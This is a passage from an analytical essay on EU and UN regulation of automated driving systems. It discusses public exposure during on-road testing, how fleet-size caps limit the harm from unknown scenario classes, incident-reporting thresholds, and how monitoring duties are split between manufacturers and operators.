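The Commission's proposed guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), requires manufacturers to analyse every reported occurrence, but the analysis need not lead to corrective action. A manufacturer that decides against a change should record why, because five unusual cut-ins in five cities may each look unimportant until someone compares them and sees that they form an obvious class.

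### The public as test subjects

Regulators are thus using catalogues that they expect to change to approve vehicles. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises this aspect of EU Regulation 2022/1426. He argues that on-road testing and surveillance after release remove the boundary between testing and deployment, that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties, and that the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

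The description is fair, because other road users have not agreed to help find missing scenario classes. But no amount of testing can show that no class is missing, so refusing approval until that uncertainty is gone would mean refusing it forever. Human driving also kills people, so delaying a system that is safer overall does harm too. It is more useful to ask how much harm an unknown class could cause before someone notices it.

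Fleet size matters a great deal here. Since 2022, the EU has limited fully automated vehicles in its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations per type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 50,000 km a year, they cover 75 million km. Suppose they meet an unknown scenario class once per 10 million km and, as in the earlier example, one encounter in 100 is fatal. The fleet would then cause an expected 0.075 deaths a year, and would have a 95% chance of meeting the class within about five months. A fleet of a million vehicles would have an expected 5,000 encounters and 50 deaths a year.

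A small fleet can therefore find a fairly common danger before it does much harm, but only if someone recognises the event. If the manufacturer notices one encounter in five, finding the danger takes about two years instead of five months. Such a fleet could drive for several years before it met an event as rare as the Cruise collision, at one per 10 to 100 million miles.

The EU is now lifting the limit, starting with valet parking. This is sensible because an unknown situation is less likely to be fatal at low speed. For motorway driving, a regulator could let the fleet grow in steps and require each step to pass a check for new classes.

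Such checks depend on what manufacturers report. The draft UN rules defined serious events using thresholds such as an injury needing medical attention or a vehicle needing a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers these thresholds too broad because they might count an injury that needs only a bandage. They are too narrow on their own for updating a catalogue, because a near miss can reveal a missing scenario class without injuring anyone. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would also cover performance limitations that pose an unreasonable risk within the ODD, so it could capture such near misses if the manufacturer recognises them.

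Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational. Under TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, written for the United Kingdom, the authority assesses the vehicle's monitoring capability at approval, and the manufacturer and the operator share the monitoring in service. If the operator keeps the video and the manufacturer keeps the catalogue, a new kind of cut-in can be recorded but never added to the catalogue as a test.
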